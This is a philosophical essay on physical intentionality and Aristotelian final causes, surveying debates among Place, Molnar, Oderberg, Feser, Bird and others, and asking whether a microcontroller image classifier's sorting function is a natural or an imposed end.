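# Physical intentionality and computation: whether a machine's ends rest on the natural powers of its materials

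## Powers, ends, and the difference between natural things and artifacts

Physical intentionality is the metaphysical thesis that the powers of ordinary physical things are directed at their effects, much as a thought is directed at its object. Salt, for example, has the power to dissolve, and according to the thesis that power is directed at dissolving even in a crystal that never gets wet. Some neo-Aristotelians, philosophers who work with Aristotle's concepts of form and purpose, go further. David Oderberg and Edward Feser identify this directedness with what medieval scholastics called finality, meaning that a thing is ordered to an end whether or not any mind has that end in view.

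If Oderberg and Feser are right, metals and crystals have ends, and so do a computer's materials before anyone builds it. But the computer's work, such as adding figures or recognising faces, may not be among those ends. An engineer may have imposed that work on materials whose natural ends are different.

The problem arises even for a small machine. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes an image classifier that runs on a microcontroller, a complete computer on one chip. Each picture enters as a grid of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The network's adjustable numbers, or weights, start out random. The chip trains them itself, and its owner can then build the finished weights into the program in the chip's permanent memory. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) collects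 benchmarks for such devices, in which a well-optimised software library gives answers ten to twenty times faster than a standard one and avoids crashes for lack of memory. Organising the chip's work better can produce these gains without any change to the silicon.

Suppose a chip of this kind sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its silicon conducts electricity in suitable conditions because of what silicon is. Someone also laid out the circuits, wrote the program and chose the training pictures so that the chip would give the right label. Which of these facts explains why the chip is *for* sorting?

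In *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini recalls a definition of computation as a process that follows a rule to turn strings of digits into strings of digits. A trained network is a computation whose rule contains many adjustable numbers that some procedure has set using examples.

### Powers and categorical properties

A power, or disposition, is a property of being able or apt to do something in suitable conditions. Its manifestation is what it brings about when exercised. Solubility is a power of salt, and dissolving is its manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with a glass that would shatter if struck. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever touches it. Powers puzzle many philosophers because two objects can differ in their powers without differing in anything they actually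 do.

On the simplest definition, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. This definition has well-known counterexamples in both directions. A fragile glass wrapped in enough packing material would not break if struck, yet most people would say that it is still fragile. In C. B. Martin's example, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if touched, so the conditional is true, but the wire lacks the disposition to conduct while it is dead.

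Some philosophers defend the simple definition by including the packing or the device in the specified circumstances. David Lewis instead required the object to have an intrinsic property that, if the object kept it for long enough, would join with the circumstances to cause the manifestation. This solves the problem of Martin's wire, though arguably not that of the packed glass. The wire example is relevant to a chip on a circuit board because it shows that what a thing would do can depend on the equipment around it as well as on its own powers.

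Philosophers contrast powers with categorical properties, such as roundness, which are supposed to be fully present without pointing to any further effect. David Armstrong, who thought that all genuine properties are like this, described them as "self-contained things, keeping themselves to themselves". The distinction is hard to draw because even a shape seems to imply a conditional. D. H. Mellor pointed out that if someone correctly counted the corners of a triangle, the result would be three. Some philosophers hold that every basic property is a power, and others hold that none is.

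### Intentionality is wider than intending

The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. A mental state has intentionality if it is about something. The term has little to do with intending in the everyday sense. Intending to buy milk is one state with intentionality, but so are believing that the shop is open and fearing that the milk is sour. What a state is about need not exist, since people can admire Sherlock Holmes.

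Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality, or directedness, into modern philosophy in 1874. He wrote that every mental phenomenon has an object "intentionally" within itself, that no physical phenomenon has anything similar, and that this therefore distinguishes the mental from the physical. Ascribing directedness to salt contradicts his claim, at least as philosophers now usually read it.

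Crane explains in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that "intentional inexistence" refers to an object's existence in the mental act, and that Brentano did not introduce the phrase to deal with objects that do not exist. Brentano used "physical phenomena" to mean appearances such as colours and sounds, which are signs of a reality that science cannot reach. His 1874 denial therefore concerns a colour seen or a sound heard, and implies little about whatever in the salt causes the appearances. Defenders of physical intentionality are arguing against a later version of Brentano's thesis, which is about material things as such.

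### Aristotle on nature and art

The contrast between what a thing does by nature and what someone has made it do is far older. Aristotle opens Book II of the *Physics* by separating things that exist by nature from things that exist through other causes. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, air, fire and water) exist by nature, because each has within itself a source of motion and rest. Motion here includes growth and change of quality. A bed or a coat has an inner impulse to change only because it happens to consist of earth, stone or some mixture of them, and not because it is a bed or a coat. A bed that falls through a rotten floor, for example, falls because it is a heavy body.

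A source of change inside a thing counts as its nature only if it belongs to the thing because of what the thing is. Aristotle gives the example of a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is in the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor. The microcontroller that trains its own weights is hard to classify because the change starts inside the chip, but it is unclear whether it starts there because of what the chip is or because a programmer put a training routine in it.

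Aristotle also reports Antiphon's argument that a thing's nature is its material. If a bed were planted and the rotting wood gained the power to send up a shoot, wood would come up rather than a bed. Antiphon concluded that the arrangement is incidental and the wood is the real nature. But wood stands to its own ingredients much as the bed stands to wood, and some early thinkers continued down to earth, fire or water. Aristotle allows that "nature" can mean matter but gives form the better claim, since a thing is more properly what it is once it has developed than while it is only potentially so. He adds that human beings come from human beings, whereas beds do not come from beds, and that human reproduction passes on the form.

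### The vine, the hammock and the heap

Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, draws Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts in three ways, using the examples of a liana vine and a hammock that Tarzan ties from living vines. One way is by the source of change. The vine sinks roots, draws up water and grows towards the canopy from within, while the hammock keeps its shape only as long as Tarzan reties and prunes it.

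Natural things and artifacts also differ in the kind of form they have. The vine has a substantial form, which makes something one natural thing with its own powers. The sign of this is that the vine's powers are more than the sum of its parts' powers. The hammock has only an accidental form, an arrangement of things that already exist. Everything it can do comes from the powers of the vines together with Tarzan's intention to lie on them.

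Natural things and artifacts also differ in the kind of end they have. Taking in water is an intrinsic end of the vine, which it has because of what it is. Holding up a sleeper is an imposed end, which the vines have only because someone arranged them and uses them for that purpose. Feser regards the three ways as closely connected, because a natural thing's ends follow from its substantial form and show in how it exercises its powers.

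A cause has an end if it is directed at its characteristic effect. It need not be aware of that effect. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser gives the example of the phosphorus in a match head, which is directed at flame and heat without desiring either. The end also need not serve a larger whole, as the work of a heart serves an animal. If silicon has ends, it has them in this modest sense.

The closest example to a chip in Feser's *Welcome to the machine* (2014) is a watch. Its metal parts tend by nature to conduct electricity and to be malleable, but not to tell the time. Even being a gear is an accidental form that a watchmaker has given to a piece of metal. Whether people made a thing is secondary for Feser. Water synthesised by a chemist has a substantial form, and he thinks plastic and glass probably do too, whereas a heap of stones at the foot of a hill has none as a heap, even though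 nobody piled it up. Refined silicon would presumably also have a substantial form, despite being made in a factory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999) defines "artifact" differently, as an object that someone intentionally made for a purpose, which would include the chemist's water. That definition classifies an object by its history, whereas Feser classifies it by its form and treats history as only a rough guide. A reader objected under the 2023 post that if a hunter hammers one rock down to a size for throwing and the weather wears another to the same size, it would be strange if only the second had a substantial form. Feser's criterion helps with this objection, because on his 2014 account the hammering makes no such difference. Whatever natural form the stone has, killing rabbits is an end that the hunter imposes on either rock.

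Feser also recognises aggregates, which are neither substances nor artifacts. Suppose Tarzan forgets the hammock, the vines die, and the knots come loose, leaving a tangle of dry fibre. The tangle has no powers beyond those of its parts, and no mind gives it an end. If it happens to hold back water, it works like a dam but is not one, because nobody built it as a dam.

In this story, Tarzan stops intending to use the hammock, and it also loses its shape. Nobody intends to use a classifier chip forgotten in a drawer, but the chip keeps its arrangement. Its weights are still in memory, and it would sort pictures again if somebody connected a battery. The hammock example doesn't settle whether the chip has kept its imposed end or is now an aggregate that behaves as if it had one, because the intention and the arrangement disappear together in that case.

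### Searle's three cases and Feser's parallel

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle draws similar distinctions for the mind by comparing three statements about thirst. A person who says "I am thirsty" after a day without water reports a real desire, which has intrinsic intentionality. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" literally has that meaning, but only because French speakers use it that way, and Searle calls this derived intentionality. A gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively. The lawn has as-if intentionality, which Searle insists is not a kind of intentionality. He uses "intrinsic" to mean real, as opposed to merely apparent or dependent on how others use or regard an object.

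Feser's proposal in 2023 was that these distinctions run parallel to the Aristotelian ones, because both sort things by where their directedness comes from.

| Directedness | Physical object | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | Natural substance (the living vine) | Intrinsic (a person's thirst) |
| Borrowed from a mind | Artifact (the hammock) | Derived (the French sentence) |
| Only apparent | Aggregate (the heap of dead vines) | As-if (the thirsty lawn) |

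Computers go in the middle row, and Feser concludes that it is a category mistake to call the human mind one.

The parallel is a factual claim, and it could be wrong or hold only in part. One possible difficulty is that Searle's list of as-if cases includes a thermostat that "perceives" changes of temperature and a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the mixture. Both are artifacts, so by the table they belong one row higher. This need not be a contradiction, because a thermostat can have a real though imposed end, regulating the heating, while talk of its perceptions remains a metaphor. But then a single machine can appear in two rows. The word "cat" on the classifier's display has derived meaning like any other English word, yet the statement that the chip *recognises* a cat may be no more literal than the statement about the lawn, so knowing that the chip is an artifact does not tell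 us which description fits.

Feser finds some support in Daniel Dennett, who opposes his view. Dennett argues that the physical facts do not determine what our words and thoughts mean, and that for the same reason nothing determines what a natural organ is for, so even pumping blood is not objectively the heart's function. He therefore rejects both intrinsic meaning and natural purpose. This is decent evidence that the same doubts apply to both, but weaker evidence that they have a common basis, since one sceptical argument can apply to two separate things.

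The top row is the hardest to defend, because it groups a vine with a thirsty person. Searle warns that if we give up the line between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything becomes mental, because everything behaves regularly. A dropped stone could then be said to want to reach the centre of the earth. Feser can agree that the stone wants nothing. On his view, mental directedness is only one form of directedness, so a stone or a vine may have a real tendency towards an end without having a mind. This answer works only if some directedness is real but not mental. If none is, only creatures with minds stay in the top row, and the vine belongs in the lower row with the lawn.

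## The case that physical powers are directed at their manifestations

The main argument for directedness without a mind compares powers with thoughts, feature by feature. A thought can be about something that does not exist, for example, and someone who wants an apple need not want any particular apple. Philosophers call features like these the marks of intentionality. William Bauer (2022), in *A Defense of Physical Intentionality*, calls the comparison the Argument from the Marks of Intentionality, and it can run as follows:

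1. Any state that has the marks of intentionality has intentionality.
2. Physical powers, such as the solubility of salt, have the marks of intentionality.
3. Therefore, physical powers have intentionality.

Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, accept premise 2 but avoid the conclusion by rejecting premise 1. They assume that intentionality is whatever distinguishes minds from other things, so any test that salt can pass must be a bad one. They describe the usual accounts of intentionality as "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that everything has some kind of mind. John Burnheim had reached a similar conclusion in an unpublished paper that he read at the University of Sydney around 1968.

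Ullin Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, accepts both premises. He argues that "intentionality" is a technical term, defined by the criteria philosophers have proposed for it. If brittle glass meets those criteria, Brentano was wrong to think they pick out only the mental, and intentionality is the mark of all dispositions, mental or not.

George Molnar, whose book on powers appeared in 2003 after his death, also accepts both premises but draws the more ambitious conclusion that powers have real intentionality. He thinks minds are special because their intentionality involves consciousness and representation, while the intentionality of salt involves neither.

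Martin and Pfeifer's dispute with Place is partly about how to use the word "intentionality", since all three agree that glass has most of the features in question. Whether glass and thoughts have anything important in common depends on premise 2 and on whether the shared features belong together or just happen to occur in both, not on how we decide to use the word.

### Directedness

Martin and Pfeifer collected five marks of intentionality from earlier philosophers and gave a mental and a physical example of each. Place found some of the physical examples contrived. A single contrived example can show that a mark isn't unique to minds, but not that it picks out powers in general, so Place tried all five marks on the same pair of sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break".

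Directedness is the most obvious mark of intentionality. If Jake fears lions, nobody can say what state he is in without mentioning lions, even if none are nearby. Martin and Pfeifer compare this with a substance that is soluble in aqua regia, a mixture of acids that dissolves gold. Nobody can say what that power is without mentioning aqua regia, even if the substance never touches any. Similarly, Place's pane is liable to *break*, just as Joe wants *to eat an apple*. Martin and Pfeifer, Place and Molnar all accept the parallel.

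However, a property is not directed at something just because explaining the property requires mentioning that thing. Explaining what a widow is requires mentioning a spouse, but being a widow is not directed at spouses in any interesting sense. One difference is that a widow must once have had a spouse, whereas a pane of glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. The comparison between powers and thoughts therefore depends heavily on the idea that what they are directed at need not exist.

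### An object that need not exist

Someone can want a spaceship whether or not there are any spaceships. In the same way, Martin and Pfeifer argue, a thing can have the power to react to a falling body of some special kind even if no such body exists.

Place preferred to treat the object as an event, such as Joe's eating an apple or the pane's breaking. The event has not happened yet, since Joe would have no reason to want something that was already over, and it may never happen. Place later noted that the pane, for example, might melt in a final conflagration without ever breaking (1999, *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*).

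Oderberg doubts that this feature tells us much about minds or powers. Some powers are bound to manifest. He counts mortality as a passive power, and if all human beings are mortal, each of them will die. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so on average half of any sample will decay in that time. Some mental states also lack the feature, since nobody can know something false or see a person who is not there. And the statement that golden mountains are possible can be true even if there are none, although it doesn't describe anyone's state of mind.

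The uranium example is weaker than the mortality example. No single atom is bound to decay by a given date, and Oderberg accepts this, since he ascribes the guaranteed power to the kind of atom and to samples of it. But a real sample may lose slightly more or less than half its atoms, so the guarantee concerns an average and not any particular event. Death is a particular event, so mortality is a good counterexample to the claim that every power might go unmanifested. Mortality still fits part of Place's description, because a person of thirty is already mortal although their death has not happened yet. A defender of physical intentionality can therefore drop the claim that every power might go unmanifested and still hold that a power exists before its manifestation.

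A different objection grew out of a 2008 exchange between Anders Nes and Crane. Crane had defined intentionality by two conditions. A thought may be about something that does not exist, and it presents its object under some aspect. Nes replied that a ball can be disposed to attract a metal pretzel even if there are no metal pretzels. It does not follow that the ball is disposed to attract a passion for shrimp-flavoured ice cream, even if no such passion exists either. The ball's disposition therefore seemed to meet both conditions. Crane answered that Nes's example concerned the wording of reports about dispositions, but he also added a third condition, that an intentional state must represent its object.

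Voltolini (2020), in *Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional*, thinks this addition does not help, because saying that a state represents something more or less repeats that it is about something. He thinks the ball fails the original conditions anyway. When Sean Connery thinks about Nessie, the supposed monster of Loch Ness, he is thinking about a particular thing that does not exist. But there is no particular pretzel, real or unreal, that the ball is disposed to attract. If we imagine two possible worlds, each with a metal pretzel in it, nothing settles whether the two pretzels are the same one. So a disposition can only lack an object, rather than have a non-existent one as a thought can. A defender might answer that the object is the possible event of attracting a pretzel. Voltolini replies that this would be generic, not a single item like Nessie.

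Many mental states differ from a thought about Nessie in the same way that the ball does. Joe, for example, may want an apple without wanting any particular one. Voltolini also has to count non-existent things among the things that people think about, which many philosophers refuse to do. His argument is a good reason not to compare powers with thoughts about individuals, but it is a much weaker objection to the comparison Place relies on, which is with general wants.

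### Indeterminacy

Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1965 that you can mean to put a book down on a table without meaning to put it in any particular spot, although you do put it in one. You can also think of a man without thinking of him as having any particular height. Martin and Pfeifer give a physical example of the same indeterminacy, a substance that is soluble in one specific solution of aqua regia. The solution must be somewhere, but the substance is not soluble in it only at that place. A pane of glass is a simpler example. If it breaks, it breaks at a certain time and into a certain number of fragments, but it was never liable to break only at that time or only into that number.

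Alexander Bird, another critic of physical intentionality, objects that every possible manifestation of a power is fully definite, and that infinitely many definite objects do not make one indefinite object. Oderberg defends the parallel by arguing that what a power is *for* can be general even though everything that happens when it manifests is particular. Bird's objection would also seem to apply to Joe, since every apple he could eat has a definite size and colour, yet few people would conclude that the object of his want is a collection of particular apples.

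Molnar confused the issue by including the decay of radium as an example of indeterminacy. Nothing settles in advance when a radium atom will decay, but chance about *when* a power manifests differs from generality in *what* it is a power to do. Even in a world without chance, a pane of glass would be liable to break, but not to break in any particular way.

Place concluded that these three marks are one. A disposition is directed towards an outcome that does not yet exist, may never exist, and has no exact form until it occurs. Apart from the difficulty about mortality, this combined mark is the best support for premise 2, because it explains why the features occur together in both glass and Joe.

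But Place also claimed that every state with this mark is a disposition, and that all mental states are therefore dispositional. Oderberg thinks this is plainly false. If Fred is watching birds through his binoculars and thinking about them, his thought is something he is doing at that moment, more like the breaking of a glass than its brittleness. Place's example of Joe wanting an apple makes this easy to miss, because a want, like brittleness, can last for hours while nothing happens. Joe's want may therefore be one of the mental states most like a power.

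### The marks that belong to language

The other two marks entered the discussion in 1957, when Roderick Chisholm restated Brentano's thesis as a thesis about the sentences we use to describe minds. Some of these sentences can be true even if the statement embedded in them is false. For example, "I hope it will rain tomorrow" does not imply that it will rain. Verbs such as "know" and "see" do imply that something is true or exists, so Chisholm used the failure of substitution to cover them. Suppose that Pat and Mike are the same person. Tom can believe that Pat denounced Mary without believing that Mike did, because he may not know that Pat is Mike.

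William Kneale proposed in 1968 to distinguish these matters by spelling, using *intentionality*, with a "t", for a feature of states and *intensionality*, with an "s", for a feature of language. Place adopted the proposal and treated directedness, possible non-existence and indeterminacy as features of states.

Martin and Pfeifer's physical example of the mark concerning truth is an apparatus that can affect the clouds so that it will rain tomorrow. Saying that the apparatus has this power does not imply that it will rain. When Place applied the mark to his own sentences, he had to write "It is liable to be true that the pane of glass breaks", which is hardly acceptable English, and his sentence about Joe's want was just as awkward. He therefore discarded the mark. Little depends on it, because powers whose manifestation is guaranteed already count against it, as does knowledge in the case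 of minds, since only truths can be known.

The failure of substitution is more interesting, because a convincing physical example would take premise 2 well beyond Place's combined mark. Molnar offered the following argument as an example:

- Acid can make a certain strip of litmus paper red.
- Red is the colour of post boxes.
- So acid can make the strip the colour of post boxes.

Molnar claimed that the conclusion does not follow. Bird replied that this depends on what "the colour of post boxes" means. If it means the colour that post boxes actually have, the conclusion follows, since that colour is red. It fails to follow only if the phrase means whatever colour post boxes happen to have, because if somebody painted all the boxes blue, the acid would still turn the paper red.

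Andrew, by contrast, may believe that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* without believing that Mary Ann Evans did, although both names refer to the same woman. Clearing up the ambiguity about post boxes solves the problem for the acid, but Andrew's case has no similar ambiguity, so Molnar's example fails.

Martin and Pfeifer's own example also uses litmus paper. Suppose that an acid could turn a piece of paper into the only pink object in a certain location, and that the only pink object there is also the only object there with a certain mass. It does not follow that the acid could turn the paper into the only object there with that mass. Place's objection is that a description of what a power could bring about does not refer to the same thing as a description of an actual result, so the example does not substitute one name for another name of the same thing. Oderberg has a simpler explanation,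 which seems right. The paper already had that mass before the acid touched it, so the acid could not *turn it into* something with that mass. He compares the mistake to a medieval puzzle from John Buridan, which concludes that you ate raw meat because you bought raw meat yesterday and ate what you bought, even though you cooked it in between.

Place tried many times to construct an example with the pane of glass, until the philosopher Mark Sainsbury convinced him that none of them worked. Place's explanation is that substitution fails when we are quoting someone, directly or indirectly. A report of Tom's belief tells us roughly what Tom would say, and Tom would not say "Mike". An example from Donald Davidson supports this account. Suppose Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. If Joe is a man, we cannot conclude that he is pleased that the bishop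 has returned, because he may not know that Victor is a bishop. We can conclude this if Joe is a dog, because nobody takes a report about a dog as a quotation.

Place inferred that the failure of substitution is the mark of quotation, not of the mental. Oderberg accepts that the failure may be linked to quotation but thinks this is an odd reason to separate it from the mind, because we can quote the views only of something that can think about objects in certain ways. He seems to be right. Davidson's dog shows that some creatures with minds lack the mark, but nobody has found a mindless thing that has it. Even Bauer, who defends physical intentionality, treats the linguistic marks as inessential to it.

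Place later identified a feature that is easy to confuse with the failure of substitution. In an example of Anscombe's, a man pumps water to fill a house's supply and in doing so poisons it. "Poisoning the water supply" truly describes what he does, but not necessarily what he intends. Place points out that the same distinction applies to animals, so it does not depend on quotation. He thinks it also applies to glass. "What happened when the stone struck the pane" may truly describe the breaking without describing it as a manifestation of brittleness.

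### Molnar's case for intentionality without representation

Molnar needs more than the marks that physical powers share with mental states. Nothing in an electric charge appears to mean anything, so he also has to show that a state can have intentionality without representing its object. He looks for examples among mental states. People can perceive things without forming beliefs about them. Sight and touch can give a person exactly the same information, so seeing and feeling must differ in something besides the information. He also argues that a pain in the foot is directed at the foot, although it does not mean "foot" in the way that smoke means fire or in the way that a word has a meaning.

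The examples from perception are not very persuasive. They suggest that perceiving involves more than believing or receiving information, but this extra element might still represent something. Pain is a better example. Oderberg responds that bodily sensations have none of the classic marks of intentionality except directedness, so it is unclear why we should call them intentional and not merely directed. If he is right, pain helps to show that something can be directed without representing anything, which is what a defender of natural ends needs, but it does not give Molnar a reason to extend the word "intentionality" to salt.

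### The charge of panpsychism

Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, argues that physical intentionality has undesirable connotations of panpsychism. He asks whether a soluble substance strives to dissolve, or a fragile object aims to break. Bird similarly objects that directedness is clear enough for an agent, who has a concept of a goal and a plan for reaching it, but ill-defined without an agent.

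Molnar replies that the charge of panpsychism begs the question, because it assumes that directedness implies a mind, which defenders of physical intentionality deny. This is a fair reply to that charge, but it does less to answer Bird, who can still ask what directedness is without striving or planning. Place's combined mark gives at least a partial answer, because it describes directedness without mentioning either.

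Mumford offers an alternative meant to keep the benefits of directedness without the risk. He proposes that when we call a glass fragile, we are characterising one of its properties by its function, or causal role, which is to make the glass break when something strikes it. We then need not suppose that the property points to anything.

It is hard to say whether this alternative avoids directedness or only renames it. Many panes never break, and in those cases the role must concern what the property *would* do, so the packed glass and Martin's electrical wire become a problem again. Mumford used the wire to argue that Place could not explain directedness by saying what would happen in suitable conditions. Place replied in the same year that Martin's argument wrongly treats causal conditionals as having the form "if p then q". If the reply works, it helps Mumford's theory as much as Place's,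 since both need an account of what an unbroken pane would do. Mumford's resistance to directedness seems to have softened. In a 2011 book with Rani Lill Anjum, he approvingly described powers as "directed".

Some panpsychists would not regard the charge as an objection. They argue that the only powers we know from the inside belong to experience, such as those in agency and motivation, and that a world of powers must therefore be a world of experience. Anyone who wants salt to have ends but no mind has to resist this argument as well as Mumford's. One possible reply is that the way we first become acquainted with powers need not show what all powers are like.

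### Two differences between thoughts and powers

Bird has proposed two further marks of intentionality that he thinks powers lack. The first is that thoughts are extrinsic, in that what a thought is about can depend on things outside the thinker. Someone with no connection to water, even through other people, arguably cannot think about water, but the solubility of salt seems to depend on the salt alone. The second is the direction of causation. A tree causes my thought about it, whereas brittleness is supposed to help cause the breaking it is directed at.

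Bauer (2016), in *Physical Intentionality, Extrinsicness, and the Direction of Causation*, replies that extrinsicness can mean two things, and that dispositions closely resemble thoughts on either meaning. He also argues that Bird's account of causation overlooks complications on both sides. Some cases make this plausible. A key can lose its power to open a certain door when somebody changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. And an intention to put a book on a table helps to cause the book's being on the table, just as a power helps to cause its manifestation. But if salt's solubility depended on its surroundings as the key's power does, it would be harder to claim that salt has a natural end, one it has simply because of what salt is.

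Livanios (2025), in *Dispositionalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Pure Powers*, mentions physical intentionality in passing as one answer to a problem about pure powers, which are powers with no categorical side. If each power gets its identity only from its links to other powers, then a full account of those links still leaves out what the power is like in itself. Bauer answers that each power has directedness within it and carries information about its manifestations. Livanios examines a rival answer, adapted from Neil Williams, in which every power contains a kind of blueprint for its interactions with all other powers in all possible circumstances.

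Livanios then imagines a world in which everything has the same single power. The blueprint of that power would still cover powers that do not exist there. Livanios argues that the single power cannot make those missing powers possible, and that this is a problem for philosophers who want to base all possibility on the powers of actual things. Livanios is criticizing the blueprint theory, not Bauer, but a similar question arises for directedness. Salt in a world without water would presumably still be directed at dissolving in water, so someone who believes in directedness needs to explain why water is possible in that world.

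### Armstrong's rejection of powers

Armstrong, who recognised only categorical properties, raised the more basic objection that intentionality would give the physical world strange and perhaps objectionable features. On his account, glass breaks because of its structure and the laws of nature, and has no further property of pointing towards breaking.

The argument from the marks cannot refute Armstrong, because premise 2 presupposes that powers exist. He can agree that "The pane is liable to break" is true and has every feature Place finds in it, but hold that structure and laws are enough to make it true. A defender needs separate reasons for believing in powers, such as the claim that laws only describe what powers do. The charge of strangeness is less serious, because part of it rests on the assumption that only minds can be directed at anything, and Molnar's answer to the panpsychism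 charge applies here too.

### Directedness without meaning or purpose

If there are powers and Place's combined mark is enough for directedness, then brittleness is directed at breaking, a *type* of event, even if no pane ever breaks. Silicon's power to conduct is directed at carrying current in the same sense. This directedness does not amount to meaning. The pane does not represent its own breaking, and no one has found a power for which it matters which of two names we use for the same thing, as it does for Andrew's belief.

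Place's point about descriptions also applies to the cat-sorting chip. A current in the chip may make the word "cat" appear on the display, but describing the current that way does not present it as a manifestation of conductivity, just as describing the noise of the window as "what woke the neighbours" does not present it as a manifestation of brittleness. The argument from the marks shows at most that silicon has an end when described as something that conducts.

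A power also does not need a purpose in the everyday sense. Place contrasts a falling body, which circumstances simply drive downwards, with systems that detect when they stray from the route to some outcome and correct themselves. Thermostats do this, but a human designer has selected the outcome. Animals can select their own goals, and people typically do so by deliberating in words. In 1996 Place wrote that selecting a goal had been the privilege of complex, free-moving animals "until recently", and elsewhere in the discussion he mentioned the development of "intelligent" machines. The pane of glass has none of these abilities. If somebody wraps it in packing material, it does nothing to get around the packing, but it is as fragile as before.

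## From directedness to final causes

Someone can accept that solubility is a power to dissolve without thinking that salt has an end. The neo-Aristotelian argument for ends needs two more premises, and it can run as follows:

1. Solubility is directed at dissolving.
2. Whatever a power is directed at is that power's end.
3. A power's end is also an end of the thing that has the power.
4. Therefore, dissolving is an end of salt.

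Premise 3 is easier to accept. Salt, not solubility, dissolves in water, so the end, if there is one, seems to belong to the salt. Oderberg therefore attributes the ends of powers to the things that have them, so that if every material thing has powers and every power has an end, every material thing has ends.

Premise 2 depends on what directedness is. Oderberg explains it as a limit built into the salt. Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), explains it as a relation between abstract types, and Bauer treats it as a kind of representation. The historian of philosophy Paul Hoffman used a less demanding notion, in which a cause is directed simply because it has characteristic effects.

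### Specific indifference

Oderberg calls the finality of a power *specific indifference*. A power is limited to a specific range of manifestations, and within that range it is indifferent to the circumstances. Salt dissolves in certain liquids, but it does not grow leaves or turn into gold in any liquid. It makes no difference whether the salt dissolves today or tomorrow, in a glass or a bucket, or in natural or artificial water.

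Only observation can settle what counts as a mere circumstance. The temperature of a liquid might be irrelevant to whether one substance dissolves in it, but essential for another. Oderberg thinks a power must always have some limit, because an ability to do anything whatsoever would not be a power. He suggests that even an omnipotent being would be limited to what is logically possible.

This definition lets Oderberg answer Bird, who doubted that directedness means anything without striving or planning. Bird also worried that a rock falling towards a road would count as directed at the road. Oderberg replies that a rock near the earth has a power to fall, and that whether a road or a stream lies underneath is only a circumstance. The path of a particular fall is one way the power manifests rather than what the power is for.

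So far, specific indifference only describes the limits of what salt can do. A sceptic could accept this description and still deny that the limits are *for* anything. Oderberg uses an argument about causation to get from limits to ends.

### How an end could be a cause

An efficient cause brings about a change, as water does when it dissolves salt. A final cause is the end for which the change happens. The scholastics held that every agent acts for an end, and they counted fire and water as agents. Oderberg argues that there could be no efficient causes without final ones. Fire burns wood but not pure water. Beta particles, which are fast electrons from radioactive decay, can penetrate a sheet of paper but not one of lead. According to Oderberg, this can only be because each cause is ordered to some effects rather than others, and without that order nothing would cause anything.

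On this view, an end is not an efficient cause. Oderberg mocks the idea of a "fininculus", a little final cause inside the salt that makes it dissolve when water arrives. A fininculus would be another efficient cause, so it would need an end of its own, and so on without limit. An end also does not act backwards from the future. Tugby points out that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, in which case there is no future cutting that could act backwards.

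Oderberg tentatively suggests that a final cause is a higher-order property, meaning a property of other properties. Salt has first-order properties such as its composition and structure. Its directedness at dissolving in water would be a higher-order property that governs how the first-order properties interact with water. Oderberg is willing to call this directedness the reason the salt dissolves, though salt does not *have* a reason the way Fred has a reason for putting salt on his salad.

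Oderberg also makes the higher-order property part of salt's essence, or what makes it salt. The four-step argument does not establish this, and without it dissolving might not count as an intrinsic end of salt. The ability to lift a certain weight is also a power, but it is not part of anyone's essence. Oderberg admits that someone could believe in real directedness and still deny that solubility is essential to salt. He finds this combination odd, since a thing's behavior seems to matter as much as its structure to what kind of thing it is.

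Even a temporary power can depend on a thing's essence. Hot water dissolves more compounds than cold water, and faster. Water doesn't have to be hot, but Oderberg traces its power as a solvent to its molecular structure whether it is hot or cold. Silicon, which conducts better when warm, looks like a similar example.

### Tugby's Platonism

Salt would presumably be soluble even in a world without water. Tugby presents the resulting puzzle as a conflict between two principles: dispositions are by nature directed at their manifestations, and an object can have a disposition that never manifests. Armstrong complained that such an object would have to point to something that does not exist.

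Tugby's solution relies on the difference between types and tokens. A token is a particular event, such as one cube of salt dissolving at noon, while a type is a general kind, such as dissolving. A cube that stays dry forever never takes part in a token of dissolving, but its solubility can still be directed at the type. Tugby is a Platonist about types: he thinks they exist as abstract things whether or not they have instances. On his view, directedness is a relation between the types *solubility* and *dissolving*, which both exist even in a world that is always dry. Aristotelians usually hold that a type exists only if it has an instance, so Tugby argues that they would have to say salt is not soluble in a world where nothing ever dissolves.

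Oderberg, who holds the Aristotelian view of types, avoids this conclusion by denying that directedness is a relation. Salt needs water to dissolve but not to be soluble, because solubility is entirely a matter of how the salt operates. Similarly, a person needs sounds to hear something but not to have the power of hearing.

Before Oderberg made his suggestion about higher-order properties, Tugby had raised two objections to views of that kind. The first was that they add to the number of things in the world, because besides solubility and dissolving there would be the further property of having dissolving as a manifestation. The second was that this property refers to a manifestation that may not exist, which is the puzzle it was meant to solve. Oderberg replies to the first that the higher-order property does more than specify a manifestation, since it is a principle by which salt operates.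 He thinks that the second mainly expresses disbelief, and that it relies on the assumption that directedness must be a relation between things that exist.

Neither reply is fully convincing. Chemists already explain that salt dissolves in water because the water molecules break the bonds between the salt's charged atoms. If the higher-order property does something more than this, Oderberg needs to say what. The example of hearing shows that we accept powers whose objects are absent, but it doesn't explain how a state can be for one absent thing rather than another.

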